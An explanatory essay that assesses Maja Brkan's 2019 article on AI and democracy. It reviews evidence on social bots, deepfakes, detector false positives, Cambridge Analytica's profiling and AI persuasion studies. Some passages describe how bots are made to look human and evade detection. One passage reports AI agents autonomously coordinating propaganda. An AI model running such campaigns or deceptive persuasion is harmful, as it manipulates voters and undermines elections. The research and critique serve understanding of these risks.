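# Maja Brkan on artificial intelligence, disinformation and democracy

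## The 2019 article and its main argument

*Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2019) is a six-page article by Maja Brkan, a scholar of European Union law, on how artificial intelligence (AI) can affect elections. It appeared in *Delphi*, an interdisciplinary journal on emerging technologies. Brkan covers social bots (software-run accounts that pass for people), political messages targeted at individual voters according to their personality, deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of things that never happened) and online questionnaires that suggest a party to vote for. She argues that AI can both threaten and protect democracy, depending on how people use it.

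Brkan was an associate professor of EU law at Maastricht University in the Netherlands when she wrote the article. She had already worked at the EU's courts. Her CV in *Formal sitting of the Court of Justice* (2021) lists five years on the staff of an advocate general and then of a judge, and six years as an associate editor of the *European Data Protection Law Review*. The Court of Justice of the European Union published the CV to mark her arrival in July 2021 as a judge of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The member states' governments have since renewed her term to 31 August 2031 through *Decision (EU) 2025/1185* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

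In September 2025 her fellow judges also re-elected her as an advocate general, a member of the court who gives a reasoned opinion on a case before the judges decide it. She had first taken on the role in October 2024, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Election of the Judges called upon to perform the duties* (2025) gives August 2028 as the end of her new mandate. The role has little to do with disinformation. The General Court's advocates general deal only with questions from national courts on six subjects, including VAT, customs and passenger compensation, as Stancu (2026) explains in *The transfer to the General Court of part of the jurisdiction*. In June 2026 Brkan gave an opinion on whether a Swiss resident owed import VAT on a sailing boat that had entered Germany for repairs, summarised in VATupdate's *On June 3, 2026, the General Court issued the AG Opinion* (2026).

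The article dates from the spring of 2019. The access dates in Brkan's notes run from 5 April to 31 May, and the European Parliament elections fell in late May, so some of her material was only days old when she used it. The elections and the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal form the article's background. Cambridge Analytica, a data company, had used Facebook users' data to profile voters for political campaigns. Schippers, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Politics*, describes the company's name as a by-word for technology-driven interference in elections.

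Her alarm was common at the time. Przybylski (2019) assumed that AI's effect on voters was "a big threat" when questioning the German government adviser Paul Nemitz in *How Artificial Intelligence Challenges Democracy*, an interview from 9 May. The European Parliament's research service held that automation and AI were widening the scope of disinformation campaigns, in a note reposted in Democracy Digest's *Disinformation and democracy*. Naja Bentzen, the analyst in that note, is also one of Brkan's sources on bots.

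### A word without a definition

Brkan uses "disinformation" throughout, treats "fake news" as a synonym and defines neither. Here, disinformation means false or misleading content that is made or spread to deceive the public or to make money, and that can cause public harm. This is close to the definition in the European Commission's 2018 communication on online disinformation, the first document cited in her notes.

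The purpose matters most. A newspaper that accidentally misreports a candidate's voting record has not published disinformation, even if the error is harmful. The usual word for an honest falsehood is "misinformation".

In most of the article, readers can supply the missing definition of disinformation themselves, but the passage on automated journalism, meaning news reports that software writes, is harder to interpret. Brkan first says that without malicious intent such software would produce false information only incidentally, with limited capacity to harm an election. She then warns against neglecting its potential to create "large-scale disinformation". She may have malicious publishers in mind here, or she may be using the word more broadly, for any falsehoods produced in bulk. The text fits both readings, but they call for different rules, because a law against deliberate deception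 would do nothing about a careless newsroom.

Much of what worries Brkan falls outside any definition of disinformation. She points out that bots can promote a candidate without spreading falsehoods, and that they carry true and false messages equally well. The harm in such cases is the false impression of how many people are speaking. She uses the broader term "manipulation" for this, but leaves it undefined, as she does "disinformation". Not defining manipulation is the more serious omission, because campaigns exist to change people's minds, and an account of how AI endangers elections has to define the point at which persuasion becomes manipulation.

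The Persian translation blurs the term further. Sara Solhchi, a law graduate in Tehran, translated Brkan's openly licensed article for a special issue on AI of the Iranian journal *Legal Civilization*. Brkan and Solhchi's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) lists "Misinformation" among its English keywords where the original has "disinformation", and its Persian title uses a phrase that simply means "wrong information". Solhchi also added footnotes explaining deepfakes, micro-targeting and other technical terms. The article's translation for a law journal outside Europe more than four years after it was published is a sign of its reach as an introduction, but not evidence for its claims.

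### The argument

Brkan starts with the ways AI tools can manipulate voters. Bots can make a candidate look popular, and a message posted by many accounts seems more reliable because it appears to come from many independent sources. Campaigns can also match an advertisement to the fears or personality of the person who sees it. A deepfake video released in the last days before a vote may do its damage before anyone can debunk it. Brkan expects these techniques to do more harm together than separately, since bots can spread a message widely while targeting increases its emotional appeal.

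From there she moves to the claim that democracies in Europe and elsewhere are under "severe threat". She leaves out a step, but it is easy to supply. An election is free only if voters make up their own minds, and people who have a fabricated picture of public opinion, or who react to pressure they cannot see, do so less than they think. But this shows only that the tools *could* make an election less free. Whether they have done so depends on how many people they reach and how many of those people then vote differently. Brkan is cautious here, writing that bots "reportedly" spread information and that a data operation "allegedly" helped to win an election, so her evidence does not fully support the article's opening sentence.

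Brkan does not require such evidence for deepfakes. She reports that commentators disagree about whether the threat is real, and replies that "the mere potential for political manipulation" justifies concern and an early regulatory response. This is defensible if early rules do little harm and waiting would make them useless. It is harder to reconcile with her requirement that any response be balanced against freedom of expression, media freedom and media pluralism (the existence of many independent outlets). Almost every means of communication has some potential for political manipulation, so potential alone cannot be enough to restrict speech. Brkan says the EU institutions, governments, media outlets and civil society are working on the balance, but she does not say where it should lie or how anyone would test a given rule.

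The General Court later applied a test of this sort, with Brkan among the judges, in a case about television, not AI. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU temporarily banned the broadcasts of RT France, a Russian state-funded channel. RT France asked the court to annul the ban. The General Court (2022), sitting as a Grand Chamber of 15 judges, dismissed the action that July in *RT France v Council*, case T-125/22.

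In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022), the judges accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression, then asked whether the limit had a basis in law, left the core of the freedom intact, served a general interest and was proportionate. They found that it met all four conditions. On proportionality, they relied on evidence that the channel had actively supported Russia's policy and had broadcast justifications of the war. EU judges deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so nobody can infer from the judgment what Brkan or any other individual judge thought. The 2019 article does not address questions of this kind about, for example, a ban on political deepfakes.

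Brkan then turns to AI as a defence. She observes that people sometimes cannot detect a harmful use of AI without AI, such as deepfakes too good for the naked eye and bots that pass for human users. In the abstract, she claims that AI can "effectively counter" such uses. This is half of her thesis, but she develops it very little. The body of the article covers it in a few lines of the conclusion, with no figures on how often detectors succeed or how often they mistake a real person for a bot.

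The last step in Brkan's argument is the most clearly legal. The EU had responded to the threat to elections largely by protecting voters' data, including through a change to the funding rules for European political parties that aimed to stop the misuse of data to influence European elections. Brkan infers from this that "it seems" data protection rules now safeguard public values such as democracy, as well as private individuals. The idea is plausible, because a campaign that cannot lawfully learn what frightens a voter will find it harder to exploit that fear, which benefits everyone affected by the election result. But this protection is limited, because a bot that posts the same slogan to everyone needs no personal data.

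*Artificial intelligence and democracy* is a six-page survey with about 55 notes, and it reports no experiments, datasets or interviews of Brkan's own. Maastricht University's research database lists it as peer-reviewed, but the notes mix academic studies with news stories and opinion pieces, so the reliability of each claim depends on the source cited for it. The article is useful for its selection of material and its legal observations.

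### Is technology neutral?

Brkan closes by claiming that "any technology is in and of itself neutral" and that it affects democracy through human use and the purposes that humans determine. Her only support is that AI can expose bots as well as run them. This shows that a broad family of techniques has good and bad applications, but not that each product is neutral, since a network of fake accounts and a program that detects them are built by different people for different purposes. A few lines earlier, she also agrees with the writer Vyacheslav Polonski that AI "silently took over democracy". Taken literally, that contradicts her claim that technology affects democracy through human decisions, but she probably meant it as a figure of speech.

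The classic objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he complained that people think of technologies as neutral tools, good or bad depending on their use, and so fail to ask whether a design has consequences before anyone uses it. His best-known example is a set of road bridges on Long Island, New York. Winner says the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people, who depended on public transport, away from a public beach. Later scholars have disputed the story; the sociologist Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that the law already kept buses off those roads. Even if the story were true, it would do little to weaken Brkan's argument, because she says that purposes matter and Moses, as Winner portrays him, had one.

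Winner's example of the tomato harvester is harder to reconcile with her argument. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanisation. Winner stresses that nobody plotted this. The growers used the machine for its intended purpose, and its size and price determined who gained. The outcome therefore has to be explained by the machine's design rather than by its use or purpose.

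In Brkan's descriptions of both bots and voting questionnaires, the tool's design contributes to the risk. She names scalability as one of the most important features of bots, because one operator can run a great many of them and so inflate the apparent support for an idea. She also describes a social bot as spreading content without revealing that it is not human. An honest campaign can use bots to repeat true statements, but cheap, numerous accounts that hide what they are will most benefit people who want to fake popular support. Her main worry about the questionnaires that match voters with parties is an "engrained bias" in the algorithm that favours one party. She adds that the risk also depends on who runs the site, but an independent organisation could build in such a bias by accident, through its choice of questions or its scoring method, and voters who used the tool as intended would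 still get skewed advice.

The best reply on her behalf is that she was writing as a lawyer about responsibility. Code cannot break the law or pay a fine, but people choose what to build, how to build it and whether to release it. If "human use" covers those choices, then the harvester and the biased questionnaire are also results of human use. This reading fits her remark that a human should ultimately be accountable for automated journalism. Winner also concedes part of the point. He finds "an obvious wisdom" in the maxim that what matters is the social and economic system around a technology, and he values it as a corrective to the belief that machines shape society by themselves.

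The reply works, but it reads Brkan's sentence as a claim that people are answerable for technology, including for effects they failed to foresee, and no longer as a claim that technology is neutral. Winner could accept the claim about responsibility without changing his essay. Taken literally, as a claim about "any technology", Brkan's sentence is wrong, as her own examples show.

Fortunately, little else in the article depends on the claim that tools are neutral. Someone who really believed this would write rules only for people who misuse the tools. Brkan also wants the makers of voting questionnaires to disclose how they match answers to parties, so that even unintended bias can come to light.

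## Social bots and deepfakes

Most of Brkan's evidence for a threat to elections concerns social bots. To make one, an operator opens an account and connects it to software through the platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs read and publish posts. The software searches for keywords, then replies to posts that contain them or floods the conversation with its own messages. It also gathers likes and followers, which make the account look established. The operator repeats this with more accounts so that messages from one source appear to come from many.

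In *Social Bots* (2017), one of Brkan's sources, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues describe building such a bot for Twitter (now X). One component detected new posts on chosen topics and another replied to them. The bot took about 30 lines of code and less than an hour to build, but it was easy to spot because it replied instantly at all hours. To make a more humanlike version, the researchers added pauses to imitate sleep and working hours, limited the number of posts and had the bot follow other users in the hope that they would follow back. People still had to write most of the content, since software could not yet keep up a convincing conversation.

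Many bots are not AI in any useful sense. Brkan does not distinguish between a script that posts a fixed slogan whenever a hashtag appears and an account that can hold a conversation. Her worry about fake popularity applies to both, but a rule written for AI would not cover the script. She also counts the bots on Facebook's Messenger service as part of the problem. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018), which she cites on Twitter's open API, treats these as a separate kind of software that does jobs such as answering common questions. A shop's Messenger bot does not pretend to be a voter, so it falls outside Brkan's own definition.

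Bots are especially useful for astroturfing, in which a business or politician runs a campaign that looks like a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens and hides its own role. The term comes from a brand of artificial grass. Bots pose as the citizens. People tend to trust messages that seem to come from many others, as the network scientist Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia told Verdict, and real users then pass those messages on. The messages don't have to be false. If a thousand fake accounts posted an accurate unemployment figure, fact-checking would not catch them.

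### How many accounts are bots?

Brkan writes that bots represent "up to a quarter of all Twitter accounts". She took this figure from *Social bots in election campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019), which cites other literature for it. Keller and Klinger themselves classed only 7.1% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties as bots before the 2017 federal campaign, and 9.9% during it.

Other estimates are also below a quarter. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter's estimate was 5% to 8.5%, according to Federal Times' *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*. A survey of the research, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), puts spam accounts, which need not be bots, at about 9% to 21%. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026) repeat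 the 2017 range in *TRACE-Bot* without a new count.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Many of them depend on Botometer, a program that scores each account from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles accounts already labelled as bots. Researchers then choose a threshold and count every account that scores above it as a bot. Keller and Klinger chose a strict threshold of 0.76.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested that threshold on accounts they already knew to be bots or humans, weighted to simulate a population with 15% bots. Of the accounts the program flagged as bots, 41% were human, and the program missed about 80% of the real bots. When the human accounts were those of German members of parliament, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

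This can happen even if the program is not wrong often. The 41% figure implies that it flagged only about 2.5% of the human accounts, but humans far outnumbered bots. If bots made up 5% of accounts instead of 15%, the same error rates would mean that about 70% of the flagged accounts belonged to people. So a researcher who wants to use the program to measure how common bots are needs a rough estimate beforehand.

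Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) make the same point about circularity in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They also repeated Keller and Klinger's study in May 2019 with the same threshold, and Botometer flagged 51.8% of the parties' followers. They then examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no social bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, Gallwitz and Kreil reported that Keller had sent them four examples of bots from the original study, and that all four accounts belonged to ordinary German businesses.

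They conclude that the best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero, whereas Keller and Klinger's percentage implied 83,000. This goes too far, because finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 7,000 bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts. They also checked the accounts 20 months after the election, by which time Twitter may have deleted some bots. But their evidence is strong enough that nobody should rely on a Botometer count without a manual check.

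### Presence and effect

Brkan lists bot activity in the 2016 US election, the Brexit referendum, the French and German elections of 2017, the Swedish election of 2018, the Catalan referendum and debates on migration in Germany and Italy. The evidence is uneven. She relies on newspaper articles for Catalonia and Italy. In the German debate, which was about a UN migration pact, the company Botswatch attributed 28% of tweets to bots. Gallwitz and Kreil write that it refused to give details, citing data privacy. The best-known figure for the US election, 400,000 bots among the users discussing it, came from an earlier version of Botometer.

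Brkan writes that bots helped to spread "(dis)information" during the 2017 German elections, but acknowledges in a footnote that their estimated impact was minimal. The footnote cites *Strategies and Influence of Social Bots in a 2017 German state election* (Brachten, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017), which studied a vote in North Rhine-Westphalia, not the federal election. Brachten and colleagues combined software with manual checks and found 61 bots among 33,481 accounts. These bots posted 336 of about 183,000 tweets. Only three had any original tweets shared, and the most successful got six retweets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election* (2017) also rated the impact of political bots in that September's federal election as "minor overall".

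Counting bots cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. A study of 900,000 tweets about Ohio's 2022 elections concluded that bots influenced what candidates posted, but this is an effect on politicians rather than voters. Its lead researcher, Philip Arceneaux, told WYSU (2026) that bots drove the negative tone and the prominence of issues in the campaign. It is hard to rule out that bots and candidates were reacting to the same news. Still, the finding fits the view the political scientist Simon Hegelich gave in an interview summarised by TUM, Munich's technical university. He thinks people often overestimate the danger of bots, which lies more in making some topics look more relevant than they are.

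### Accounts run by language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can now do the writing that Grimme and colleagues had to leave to people. Researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users' posts during the 2024 US campaign, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). The Clemson report, *Digital Yard Signs*, counted 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes for these accounts by mid-September, or about eight reactions per account. A typical reply got several dozen views.

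Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, classed about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts about the 2024 election across X as AI-generated. A small minority of the accounts sharing such material posted 80% of it. Like the bot counts, the text figure is sensitive to false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts would by itself produce most of that 1.4%. An AI-generated post also isn't necessarily false or the work of a bot.

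More recent networks have mostly attracted little attention as well. Two Six Technologies, a security company, studied Russian and Chinese fake accounts from 2024 to 2026. The typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts had original content, compared with 10% for the whole group, as Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports. Brkan emphasises scale, but in this study a few accounts with real audiences mattered more than the many without them.

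The Insider described a pro-Republican network with 4.7 million views, where nearly half of the posts drew likes or comments. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that users of the Chinese platform Weibo became more likely to engage with another user's post after a language-model bot had commented on it. The study did not measure political opinions.

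More alarming research examines how such accounts could act together. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a modelling study in which AI agents coordinated without human direction. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of agents that imitate human social behaviour, but add that their ultimate impact "is not predetermined". Brkan's description of bots fits today's technology better than it fit the technology of 2019, but the evidence that bots change votes remains thin.

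### Automated journalism

Brkan's second route from AI to disinformation is software that writes news. She thought its errors would be incidental, which was reasonable in 2019, when such software mostly inserted football scores or company earnings into templates. Language models can now write an article on any subject without source data. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites that published AI-generated news with little or no human oversight.

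Brkan distinguishes malicious publishers from those who make honest mistakes. Many of these sites fit neither group, because their owners want advertising revenue and do not care whether the articles are true. Her demand that a human verify the output and take responsibility for it suits this case well, since it does not require proof of intent to deceive.

### Deepfakes and the argument from potential

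Brkan considers deepfakes an "even more significant threat". She describes two methods, swapping a face and making a person appear to say something they never said. She says deepfakes can be used in politics to harm an opponent, for instance with a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, or to flatter a candidate, who might appear to shake hands with world leaders or comfort the sick. The flattering kind may be harder to expose, because a politician will usually deny a damaging video at once but has every reason to keep quiet about a flattering one.

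The timing of a deepfake's release is the best argument for Brkan's view that the "mere potential" for manipulation justifies early regulation. A country cannot easily repeat an election, so lawmakers who wait for proof that a late deepfake changed the result will act too late to prevent the harm. Brkan also cites an opposing view from the journalist Russell Brandom, who wrote in The Verge in March 2019 that deepfake propaganda was a "false alarm" and that the threat "hasn't materialised".

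Brkan's one real example is a poor reply to Brandom. She says that doctored videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, demonstrate the danger of deepfakes. But the video that spread in May 2019 was not a deepfake. Someone had slowed a genuine recording to about 75% of its speed and adjusted the pitch, which made Pelosi sound drunk. Ordinary editing software can do this, so a crude fake can reach millions of people without AI, which supports Brandom's side.

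Later experiments also suggest that video adds less persuasive power than Brkan feared. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented made-up political scandals to Americans in several formats. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of the participants, but text and audio versions of the same stories convinced about as many.

A case with the method and timing that Brkan had imagined soon occurred in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. The country was entering its pre-election silence, when the media may not report on the campaign, so the recording was harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second. The recording's effect on the result is still unknown. Many commentators blamed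 it, but Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in 2024 and found no proof that it had decided the election. They pointed to other causes, including longstanding distrust of institutions.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how serious the consequences can be when a court acts on potential influence. In December 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had won after a surge in popularity on TikTok. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. The court did not establish how many voters these accounts had persuaded. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and never on the basis of classified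 intelligence alone.

In the United States, national party committees were using AI-made advertising well before the midterms of November 2026. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI-generated images of the disasters it predicted for a second Biden term. In October 2025 the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, talking about the government shutdown. Schumer had said the words in an interview with a news outlet, but the footage was fake. Brandom's "false alarm" therefore no longer describes how campaigns behave, though these examples do not show whether the advertisements changed any votes.

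Potential harm alone can justify some measures but not others. A duty to disclose AI-made footage places little burden on an honest campaign, so lawmakers need not wait for proof of harm before imposing it. Banning a type of speech or annulling a vote requires much stronger evidence. Jungherr, in *Political Disinformation*, warns that efforts to fight disinformation can suppress dissent, and that accounts of the threat often go beyond the evidence.

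### Can AI detect deepfakes?

Brkan hopes that AI will catch the deepfakes that people miss. In a competition that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, however, the winning program classified only about 65% of previously unseen videos correctly. Detectors then improved on standard tests, but those tests were easier than real life. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that had circulated in 2024. On a common measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

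Bots have also become harder to detect because language models vary the wording of posts. One response, as in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), is to examine an account's past instead of its posts, but outsiders need the platform's data to do this. Chen and colleagues could get Botometer scores only for accounts created before May 2023, because Twitter had closed the API that Botometer relied on.

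A detector can also do harm by labeling a genuine recording as fake, which gives a politician caught on tape an excuse. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose work on deepfakes Brkan cites, call the benefit liars get from such doubt the "liar's dividend". In experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal as misinformation, but that the tactic largely failed when there was a video.

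## Micro-targeting and voting advice applications

Micro-targeting means using data about individual voters to choose which political message each person or small group sees. Much of it is unremarkable. For example, a party might advertise family benefits to parents and student benefits to students, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe in *Online Political Microtargeting* (2018). Brkan worries more about psychographic profiling, which sorts people by inferred personality traits so that a campaign can fit its messages to them. She uses Cambridge Analytica as her example.

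### How Cambridge Analytica profiled voters

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, set out Cambridge Analytica's method in a 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*. The company never answered the allegations, so the FTC could treat them as fact under its rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*.

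The work began in 2014 with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge who already had a Facebook app. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars to answer questions and let the app read their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first. The app then displayed a promise not to download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. It also took data from their Facebook friends without the friends' consent, which Facebook's rules still allowed. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and through them it collected data from 50 to 65 million friends.

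Kogan next compared the users' survey answers with the public pages they had "liked", and trained an algorithm to predict five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from likes alone, so he could score the users' friends too. More than 99% of the people whose data the app took had never answered a survey question, although Brkan writes that the profiles came "mainly" from a personality quiz. Their scores were estimates, and Kogan generally wanted at least ten liked pages before he trusted a score.

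A campaign can use a personality score only if it knows whose score it is, so Kogan and the firm matched the Facebook profiles to US voter records by name, date of birth and location. Brkan does not mention this step. The firm added commercial data, scored people on partisanship and other attributes, and looked for clusters of similar voters. Campaigns could then write an advertisement for each cluster and pay Facebook to deliver it.

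### What the investigators found

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reported its final conclusions to Parliament after examining 31 of Cambridge Analytica's servers and 700 terabytes of data. It found that the firm relied mostly on standard methods and free, widely used software. The firm had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. A 2015 inventory listed ten psychographic data points for each of 30 million people. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted that the processing worked as well as their bosses claimed.

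Brkan rightly hedges when she says the operation "allegedly" helped Donald Trump win in 2016. The ICO suspected that the campaign had used some of Kogan's data, but could not determine whether any particular part of the data had been used. Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, told CBS in 2017 that he had not used psychographic profiles because he didn't think they worked, although he had an obvious interest in taking the credit himself. Brkan's unhedged statement that the campaign "widely used" psychographic targeting is stronger than this evidence supports.

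Brkan has less support for her claim that a similar manipulation "apparently" contributed to the Leave victory in the Brexit referendum. The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. Kogan's data could not have helped, because the records he passed on concerned American voters. Brkan cites a post on the website of NOTA UK, a group that wants a "none of the above" option on ballots, and Cambridge Analytica's own sales proposal to the campaign group Leave.EU, which shows only what the firm hoped to sell.

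In fairness, the ICO's letter came out more than a year after her article. In May 2019 Monteleone also wrote, in the European Parliament research service's *Artificial intelligence, data protection and elections*, that the firm had "allegedly" sought to manipulate voters in both countries. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), published after the investigation, still describes the company as involved in Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign.

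Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) reasonably objected that newspapers had treated a letter of limited scope as if it cleared the Leave campaigns generally. The ICO confirmed that Vote Leave gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had worked closely with Cambridge Analytica's parent. AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools to find other users who resembled the people in the data. If Brkan had this in mind, similar targeting did take place, but it wasn't personality profiling, and the ICO never tried to measure whether it won any votes.

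### How much does targeting add?

People arguing about Cambridge Analytica often mix up three things: how persuasive a message is, how much targeting adds to its persuasiveness, and whether it changes the election result. A large effect on one is little evidence of a large effect on the others.

In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported from 59 randomised experiments that conventional political advertising has a small effect, regardless of the message, sender or audience. Targeting adds only a fraction of that effect, so the addition is hard to detect.

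The early evidence for psychographic targeting came from consumer advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues showed Facebook users advertisements that did or did not match their inferred personality. The matched advertisements received up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes this as the first experimental validation of the approach. But buying cosmetics is a smaller decision than choosing a government. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's algorithm had picked which users saw each version instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may have come from differences between the two groups of users.

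Simchon and colleagues had 440 people in one study and 804 in another rate ten real British political advertisements from Facebook, and measured each person's openness to experience. People found an advertisement slightly more persuasive when its estimated appeal to open-minded readers fitted their own score. The effect was less than half as large when ChatGPT had rewritten the advertisements to suit more or less open people, and with the older GPT-3 it was not statistically significant. In the researchers' illustration, a well-matched advertisement would lead about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to find a message persuasive than a poorly matched one would. The studies measured how people rated advertisements, not how they voted. A campaign without any data would also send everyone its best single message, which is harder to beat than a poorly matched one.

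Two experiments made that tougher comparison. Ben Tappin and colleagues reported in 2023 that messages chosen by voters' characteristics were at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested. Using more than one characteristic did not help further. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four issues for individual participants, using up to nine facts about each person. The tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and generic ones by 6.20, a difference too small to rule out chance, though on sanctions against China the generic message was clearly better. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person still shifted opinion by 3.12 points.

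These studies all predate 2025 and used models that are now old, but later work has not strengthened the case for targeting. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no evidence that tailoring made them more persuasive. Where tailoring does help, telling people about it may not do much to counter it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that personality-matched advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned readers about them. Overall, targeting by issue or demographic group seems to work sometimes, but there is less evidence for targeting by personality, the version Brkan emphasises.

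### From a small effect to an election

Suppose a campaign shows an advertisement to a million voters and half of them notice it. If a generic version wins over 0.5% of those 500,000 people, it gains 2,500 votes. If targeting makes the advertisement 70% more effective, it gains 4,250 votes, which is 1,750 more. If all of those extra votes come from the opponent, the margin changes by 3,500. The 70% is Tappin's most favourable result, and the other inputs are invented. For comparison, Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes. Targeting on this scale could decide a very close race but not an ordinary one, and the opposing campaign is probably using it too.

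Experiments usually pay people to read the message, so they don't account for the half of the audience that would otherwise fail to notice it. For this reason, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

Targeting may also matter in ways that a persuasion experiment cannot measure. Bennett and Lyon (2019) suggest in *Data-driven elections* that data may be much more useful for mobilising supporters and donors than for converting undecided voters. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) formally models a challenger who knows every voter's preferences and sends private, verifiable information to different groups. The challenger can then persuade both left-wing and right-wing voters, each group for its own reasons, when no public message would have won over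 both. The danger is that voters don't hear what the candidate tells other people, even though nobody in the model lies or exploits a neurosis.

Brkan's claim that targeting makes disinformation worse also has some support. *On the Use of Proxies* describes research on advertisements by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation. People whose ethnicity matched an advertisement's intended audience were less likely to spot misinformation in it or to report it.

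### Persuasion without a profile

Since 2019, AI has become far more persuasive without needing psychographic profiles. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. On political issues, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser by about 7p.

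The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So a campaign could mislead people with many plausible claims, without knowing anything about their personalities. However, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later.

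Those participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the unnoticed influence Brkan fears. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The hidden persuasion had less effect apparently because the subject rarely comes up on its own.

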